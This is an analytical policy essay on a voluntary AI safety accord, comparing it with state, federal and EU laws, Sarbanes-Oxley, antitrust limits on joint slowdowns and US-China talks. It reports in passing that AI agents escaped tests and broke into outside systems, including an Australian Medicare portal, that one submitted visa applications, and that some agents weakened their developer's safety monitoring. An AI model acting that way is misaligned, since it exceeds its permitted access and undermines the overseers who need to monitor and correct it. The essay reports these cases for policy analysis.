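The accord could still have had some influence in advance. OpenAI probably knew by 24 September that its leaders would be meeting Trump, and it may have seen Zuckerberg's draft. A company about to promise that its models won't get into systems in "unintended ways" might not want to launch one in October that ignored its limits. But no direct evidence supports this, and OpenAI had enough other reasons. The escape on 20 September came before the state dinner at which Zuckerberg and Johnson reportedly first discussed the idea. Altman gave a different explanation on 2 October, saying, as Stan reported, that the paused run needed more progress on alignment and monitorability, given how fast the model's capabilities were advancing.

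The episode therefore gives little support to Altman's claim about social force. If OpenAI was willing to give up a launch and a training run before anyone had signed, another pause next spring will not by itself show that the accord is working. Better evidence would be a signatory holding back a model because its new auditor or board committee objected.

### What the signatories have done since

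For two months after the signing, most of the visible activity came from the government. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traced the Super Intelligence Force's first "action" to an incident at Anthropic in which a model being tested had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability".

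The Force also told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord does not call for such reports. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

The companies made their first dated promises on 3 December, when the Force met all six signatories to discuss putting the accord into practice. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out what they agreed to, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's wording.

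| Date | Promise | What an outsider could check on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Nothing, unless the company or the auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Whether the company has announced one |
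| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Nothing, unless the company announces it |

The meeting is the best evidence so far for Altman's view. He predicted that people would point to the accord. Nine weeks later officials did, and got six companies to accept deadlines that the accord lacked. A company that had signed nothing could have declined to discuss an auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on 31 December and receive its first report in 2028.

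The new wording is also loose in places. The accord's clause on break-ins covered access in "unintended" ways, but the White House statement uses "unexpected" instead. A developer that had predicted its agent might break out could argue, perversely, that the break-in was not unexpected. Controls are to monitor alignment around "critical areas", but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that nobody had fully defined those areas.

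Neither Stan nor Reuters named an auditor that any signatory had hired. The new dates suggest that at least some of the six still had work to do, though others may have been ahead. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in 2024, and if that committee meets in January to review the accord, OpenAI will have done what it said without creating anything new. It is also unclear whether the signatories are holding the accord's regular meetings on standards. They met on 3 December, but they were meeting with the government's task force, and the published results were deadlines rather than shared standards.

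None of this amounts to a breach. The accord set no dates, and the first of the new deadlines had not arrived as of 6 December, so no company could have missed it yet. Evidence of compliance is lacking, however, and may still be lacking after the deadlines pass. If Meta has said nothing about an auditor by the first week of January, it may still have hired one quietly, since it promised only to hire an auditor, not to announce it. A leaked email showing that Meta had not even approached a firm would be evidence of a breach. The roadmap is the only exception. Companies promised to announce it, so if one stays silent past 31 December, the public will be able to see that it broke its promise.

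## What a law would add to the accord

The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" one day to turn the accord's controls and audits into law. Several governments already have laws that cover some of these measures, and those laws apply to most of the same companies.

### The rules that already exist

The only federal measure is Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which deals mainly with cybersecurity. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the order encourages developers to give the government access to these models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, but the administration dropped that after companies complained.

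Taking part in the order's tests is voluntary. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. A developer could refuse the tests, or do badly on them and release the model anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. Unlike the accord, the order does provide an examiner that the developer neither chooses nor pays.

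California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report on each new model and may not make materially false statements about how it manages those risks. Brookings observed that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. Under the law, a company can no longer quietly drop those practices when a rival gets ahead.

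New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The original version required outside audits, but negotiators dropped that requirement after months of talks heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires the largest developers to have a third party check every year whether they are following their own frameworks. The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify this. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

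The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the European Union, including American developers. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has such risk. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

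| | June 2026 order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | No | Yes, under the company's own framework | Yes, as in California | Yes, as in California | Yes |
| **Internal team** | No | The framework must cover internal governance | As in California | As in California | No |
| **External auditor** | No | No | No | Yes, every year | No, but the Commission can appoint experts |
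| **Board committee** | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Who checks** | The NSA and other agencies, if the company agrees | State attorney general | State attorney general and a state AI office | An independent auditor and the state attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| **What the company must publish** | Nothing | Its framework and a report on each new model | As in California | At least what California requires | A summary of its training data |
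| **Maximum penalty** | None | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws requires a board committee, and only Illinois requires an annual outside audit. The accord therefore includes more layers of checking than most of the laws. The laws are stronger on public disclosure and on consequences for a company that does nothing.

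The maximum penalties also differ. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the European maximum of 3% of revenue would be about $12 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### What a statute can supply

The fullest American draft is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model is a frontier developer. A "large" one has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. The figures for a "very large" one are $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

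**Companies that did not sign.** Under a size test like this, Microsoft and Amazon would be covered if they had trained a large enough model, whether or not their leaders liked the rules. Nvidia could also use the test to work out whether it was a frontier developer, which the accord leaves the company to decide for itself. In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

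The accord does not define "independent" for auditors. The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay for the audit, but the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would need experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The lead auditor would have to sign the report, which must disclose conflicts of interest.

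This annual audit shares a weakness with the accord because it measures a company against a framework that the company wrote. For very large developers, the bill therefore also requires a second examiner, an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. It must judge whether the company's precautions are adequate and whether the company follows them. In the earlier example of an alarm that goes off only after an agent contacts a thousand computers, an accord auditor could report that the alarm worked, but a licensed verifier would also have to judge whether a thousand was a sensible threshold.

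A verifier can lose its licence if the models it assessed turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had found the flaw and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. It therefore has a commercial reason to report problems, even though the developer pays it.

The standard for judging whether precautions are adequate is less satisfactory. Under this standard, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate either, and a developer that expects its model to cure cancer could justify a great deal of risk.

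**Access.** Under a private contract, an auditor sees only what the developer agreed to show. The bill would give auditors a right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Developers could still require auditors to read sensitive material on site and bar them from taking notes. An auditor that could not see something important would have to say so in its report, which would go to the government and the developer at the same time.

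**Incident reports.** California's SB 53 was already in force when an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but its definition generally requires actual harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with an earlier federal draft, gives death, bodily injury and property loss as examples of such harm. A breach that hurt nobody would probably not qualify, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it.

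The FRONTIER Act's definition includes "loss of control" of a model, even if no one is injured. OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe this had happened. But the report would have gone confidentially to the US Commerce Department, and the bill's reporting clause does not require anyone to warn the victim, so Australia could still have been waiting for a warning in September. To close this gap, a legislature would have to add a duty to notify the system's owner, much as data-breach laws require companies to notify their customers.

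**Fines.** A fine, F, adds to what a company loses when it is caught, so the earlier condition for a promise that pays to keep becomes

C < d × (L + F)

with C, d and L again standing for the cost of keeping the promise, the chance of discovery and the lost business. Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million, discovery would cost the company $1 billion in lost business, and the chance of discovery is 10%. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company skips the measure. A $1 million fine adds only $100,000 to the expected loss. Even the FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine of up to $1 million a day, charged for a whole year, would raise the total only to about $137 million.

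If there were no fine, but compulsory audits and publication raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected loss would become $500 million and the company would pay for the measure. The numbers are invented, but they are a reason for legislators who have to bargain to give up some of the fine before they give up publication. Under the bill, a developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each annual audit within 30 days of receiving it.

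The accord gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a model, and the state laws rely on disclosure and fines. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

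A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing either would require a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

This emergency power is much more limited than the federal regulator that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed. A company would not need permission before releasing a model. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September because of doubts about its honesty and obedience, might well not have met the threshold of "imminent catastrophic risk", in which case OpenAI would still have decided whether to release it.

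### The example of Sarbanes-Oxley

American company accounts went through a similar change in 2002. Enron, an energy trading company, had gone bankrupt the previous December after hiding huge debts. It had all four of the accord's layers: financial controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee led by an accounting professor. But in 2000 its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, including some of the internal auditing. Enron was also paying one member of the board's audit committee $6,000 a month as a consultant.

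The accounting profession policed itself at the time, and the big firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a clean review weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. After the telephone company WorldCom admitted to an even larger fraud in June 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within about a month, with only three votes against it across both chambers.

The Act kept the layers that Enron had and made rules for each of them.

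| What the accord leaves open | What Sarbanes-Oxley requires for company accounts |
|---|---|
| Which directors count as independent | Members of the audit committee may take no consulting or other fees from the company and may not be affiliated with it |
| Who chooses the auditor | The audit committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor |
| What an auditor may not do | Auditors may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems or do its internal auditing |
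| Whether directors need expertise | The company must disclose whether the committee has a financial expert and, if not, why |
| Who answers for the controls | The chief executive and finance chief certify the accounts, and face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones |
| Who checks the auditors | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies |

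If Congress applied the same rules to AI safety, OpenAI's managers could not choose their own auditor, and a firm that had helped design OpenAI's controls could not assess them. Altman would have to certify personally that the controls worked. An inspector would visit the audit firm and check its file on OpenAI to see whether the auditors had done the tests they described.

Research suggests that the oversight board's inspections matter. Some countries long refused to let the board inspect their audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared firms that faced inspection with firms that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls and to warn that a client might fail. Both groups followed the same American auditing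 standards, which suggests that inspection had an effect of its own.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies in the years around the Act, and that those firms had tended to do poorer work. But inspection did not make auditing reliable. In 2023 the board's staff found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined.

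The Act was also expensive. In a survey of 217 large companies, complying with its internal control rules cost an average of about $4.4 million in the first year. Small companies paid more relative to their size, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from having an auditor check those controls.

Safety auditors have much less to audit against than financial auditors do. Accountants had spent decades agreeing on how to measure profit before Congress required them to report it honestly, but nobody has comparable standards for whether an AI model is safe. The FRONTIER Act would have each verifier propose its own tests when it applies for a licence, and the Commerce Department would revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. That is probably the best anyone can do for now, but two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

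Akerman compared the Illinois law to federal securities law because it requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and does not let the state decide which models are good or bad.

### The bills in Congress and the fight over preemption

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in early June. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explained that the draft would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, a permanent legal basis. The July bill, H.R. 9925, covers only frontier models. Its other sponsors include the Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin and the Democrat Scott Peters.

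In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day.

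The FRONTIER Act covers internal controls and outside audits in far more detail than the accord does, and auditors would have to assess whether senior staff had real authority over safety. But Trahan's summary of the bill contains no requirement for a board committee, which Congress could take from the accord.

Most of the political argument is about preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, but it can't repeal a state statute. In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and not to create any new federal body to make AI rules.

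The June draft partly addressed this with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted the bill to preempt less state law and give federal officials stronger powers.

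The July bill moved in that direction on both points. It would now preempt only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, and it adds the emergency orders. State laws on child safety, how people use AI and general business conduct would survive. However, Trahan's summary mentions no three-year limit, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would also give rule-making powers to a new Commerce Department official, which fits poorly with the White House's request in March.

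Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow fifty different rulebooks. That worry is reasonable for AI law in general but weaker for frontier laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three frontier laws have nearly identical definitions and duties, so a developer that complies with the Illinois law has already done most of what the other two require. Illinois has also preempted its own cities by reserving AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

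A better argument for a single federal law is that only the federal government has the classified information and national reach to suspend a model. But this is a reason to add federal powers, which Congress could do while keeping state laws in place. Congress often sets a minimum standard that states may exceed.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have at least a year after enactment before their published frameworks and first audits were due. If preemption of the state laws took effect on the day the president signed the bill, developers would have fewer legal duties during that time than they have today. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

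### The suit to stop frontier development

Rather than wait for Congress, Public Citizen and other nonprofits went to court in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They sued all of the accord's signatories except Nvidia, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

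California's unusually broad Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a judge can order a company to stop one. In principle, then, a court could halt a model under existing law, a power the accord does not provide.

The nonprofits face several obstacles. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice. Courts may also decline to act when an order would require them to settle complicated policy, and a judge here would have to decide which models were too advanced and when work on them could resume. The companies will probably also argue that California already chose, in SB 53, to regulate frontier models through disclosure rather than a ban. The nonprofits can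 answer that requiring reports about a dangerous activity does not make the activity fair.

A complete victory looks unlikely, and it would bind only the five defendants, leaving other developers free to carry on. The suit also uses executives' frankness about risk as evidence against them, so their lawyers will now advise them to be less frank. A partial result might be more useful, since a suit that survives the early stages could force the companies to hand over internal safety records.

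### Objections to legislating now

Opponents of a new law argue that AI changes too fast for legislators to keep up. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accepts the premise and concludes that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency, because a rule that makes companies publish their safety methods doesn't dictate those methods. The FRONTIER Act takes much the same approach and leaves many details to regulations that officials must review every year.

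A serious flaw in the bill is that the Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but could not lower it. If researchers found a way to train equally capable models with a twentieth of the computing power, a model that would have needed 10²⁷ operations would need only 5 × 10²⁵, and its developer would escape every duty in the bill until Congress amended it. Letting officials lower the threshold too would fix this, although companies would be less certain about who was covered.

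Another objection is that regulation favours large companies because they can afford it. Small companies' experience under Sarbanes-Oxley shows that this does happen. Franklin answered in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act focuses on only a "handful" of companies. The arithmetic mostly supports this. A developer that only just counts as large spends about $333 million a year on AI. If an audit cost $20 million, it would add 6% to that spending, which is noticeable but unlikely to be ruinous. For a developer that only just counts as very large, the same audit would add 0.6%, though the developer would also have to pay a verifier. A start-up that has spent $100 million would not have to pay for an audit or a verifier.

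Large companies could still gain influence less openly, because regulators will base the minimum requirements on what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already do. State legislators have tended to do this already. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The objection that matters most to the Trump administration is that rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. However, since 2023 China has required companies offering generative AI to its public to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Those rules are largely about political content. A Chinese company that sold a large enough model in the United States would also fall under the FRONTIER Act, at least on paper.

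How much a law would slow American companies depends on which parts of it Congress passes. A published framework, an annual audit and a 72-hour incident report take staff time, but the company can keep training its model meanwhile. During a 90-day suspension, a rival could overtake the company. Legislators who take the China objection seriously therefore have reason to set a high bar for suspensions, as the FRONTIER Act does, but little reason to oppose the audits and reports.

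## Whether companies and countries can hold back together

In his September interview with Vanity Fair, Altman named two steps that go beyond the accord. One was an antitrust exemption, which he said companies would need to discuss a joint slowdown. The other was a common set of safety standards for the United States and China, with each country able to verify the other's compliance. "I think they could do it," he said of the two governments, as Stan reported. Both steps address the disadvantage a developer faces if it slows down while its rivals carry on.

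### Why companies race when they would rather not

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose between racing and pacing. The scores below run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) and reflect both profit and the risk of a serious accident.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

In what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, laboratories A and B both prefer pacing together (3 each) to racing together (2 each). But by racing, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each.

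A promise to pace doesn't change any of these scores, but an enforceable agreement does. If d again stands for the chance of discovery and F for the penalty, now measured in points, then pacing is the better choice when

d × F > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of just over 2 points is enough, but if they catch one in ten, it has to be more than 10 points.

Repeated rounds can sometimes deter racing as a penalty would. If A races once and B responds by racing from then on, A gains one point now and loses one in every later round. Pacing is worthwhile for A if there is always a better than even chance of another round. But B has to notice A's cheating quickly, and A must not expect to get so far ahead that later rounds stop mattering. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since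 about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A laboratory that expects this to continue may think that racing once will give it a decisive lead.

The scores could also be wrong. If executives fear an accident enough, they might value racing against a rival that paces at only 2.5 points. Each laboratory would then willingly pace without a penalty, as long as it could see the other doing so. At least one company has described itself this way. The legal site Lawfare quoted a market leader as saying it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

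Amodei's proposal starts with that kind of proof. Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they could examine training as well as finished models. Under Anthropic's version, the evaluators work in its offices on computers it supplies and are free to make their findings public, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Such evaluators could notice an undeclared training run much more easily than an auditor who visits once a year. Anthropic had begun working with some by November, its chief executive reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

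### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement between OpenAI and Google to delay their next models by six months could look a lot like limiting output. Companies that lose a private antitrust suit pay three times the damage they caused, and executives who fix prices can go to prison.

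The American government has treated an agreed delay as a conspiracy before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a cooperative research programme as cover for an agreement not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies would be delaying the source of the danger, whereas the carmakers had allegedly delayed a safety improvement, but judges may not find that difference decisive. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the justices refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

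Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. The four named subscribers want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services, and argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

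The subscribers have to show there was an agreement, and public enthusiasm for an essay is weak evidence of one. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier", and Musk posted "Dario is right", but neither named a speed, a date or a model. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs need more than similar behavior by companies to proceed with an antitrust conspiracy case.

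Evidence of private contacts would help the subscribers more. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). If those talks covered only test methods, they were probably lawful, but notes showing that the companies had discussed when to release their models would be much more damaging.

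### Whether Altman has been consistent

Altman seems to have contradicted himself about exemptions. On 11 September he said that companies would need them, and two days later he wrote on X that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Vanity Fair published the earlier remark on 5 October, three weeks after the post.

The two statements are compatible because the remark to Vanity Fair was about a joint slowdown, while Altman's post was about giving the public confidence in OpenAI's safety. The company can do that largely by itself, without a rival's permission or a waiver, for instance by writing a safety case before it trains a model.

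OpenAI's other statements are harder to reconcile with his remark. Lehane thought the three companies could coordinate on safety without a waiver. That is reasonable for shared tests, but Altman had told staff earlier in September that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other laboratories. In November he and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree not to pass certain capability thresholds without enough safeguards. Altman had said in September that the laboratories would need an exemption even to discuss such a limit, unless a government imposed it.

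### Exemption, guidance or law

Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials would not have to join. Some of the people who could grant the waiver objected. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

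The administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning that they want to protect themselves from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a request for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Among critics outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow.

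Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its terms. If every company agreed to improve its models at half the usual rate, their ranking would stay much the same, which suits the leader. A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would hold back the leader first and let the others catch up. Officials could reasonably refuse to exempt the first kind of agreement but still allow the second.

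Congress has considered a smaller exemption. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. As described, the exemption would protect OpenAI if it warned Google about an escaped agent, but not if the two companies agreed to train more slowly.

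In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, and the most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would still be useful. One panellist said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and warned against asking agencies to trade off competition against other social goals. A third thought that the companies had already shown they lacked the right incentives and that the government should regulate them in advance. The Chamber printed the answers without names or a count, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how widely experts hold each view.

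Companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines at the end of its term, and the Justice Department and the FTC asked for views on possible new ones in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The uncertainty seems to discourage collaboration. Just Security reported that employees of some leading developers have said off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason the companies don't collaborate more. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial work, such as joint safety testing.

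A company can already ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", in which officials state whether they would challenge a particular plan. The letter covers only the department's own plans to challenge, so the subscribers could still sue. A statutory exemption could prevent that, but an American exemption would not apply in Europe. Constantin noted that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. In 2021 the EU fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

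A law that set the pace would avoid most of this. If Congress forbade training above some threshold without a safety case, Google and OpenAI would be following the same rule without having made an agreement with each other. The law would also provide the inspector and the penalty that the payoff example needs. Amodei moved in this direction in November by proposing legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

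The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. Competitors in many industries write standards together, and courts usually judge the results under antitrust law's rule of reason. The companies could fairly safely agree on how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, but agreeing not to release a model before July would be legally risky, even if someone called it a best practice. They could also get into antitrust trouble by exchanging release plans or writing a standard that shut out a competitor.

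Trump's signature does not give the companies that signed the accord immunity from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials knew about it and tacitly approved it. The signatories' lawyers will probably insist on a written agenda and keep schedules off it, so the accord's meetings are unlikely to produce the joint slowdown Altman had in mind.

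### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in late September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that the White House confirmed the channel. Altman went to the state dinner but said he was not in the room for the substantive talks.

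Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would have good reason to suspect an attack, and a quick call from Washington could persuade them that it was an accident. But the call would help only if China answered it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel would also be used only after something had gone wrong, and it would not require either government to slow down or test anything.

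Trump did not want to go much further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he told reporters on the day he signed the accord, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. This is A's reasoning in the payoff example when A believes it will win by racing. That reasoning is weaker if an accident in either country could hurt both, because being ahead doesn't protect Americans from an AI agent that escapes from a Chinese company.

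The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). That goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. However, a government can easily claim to have a human involved, and its rivals would have difficulty checking whether that person has any real say in the decision.

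### What inspectors could check

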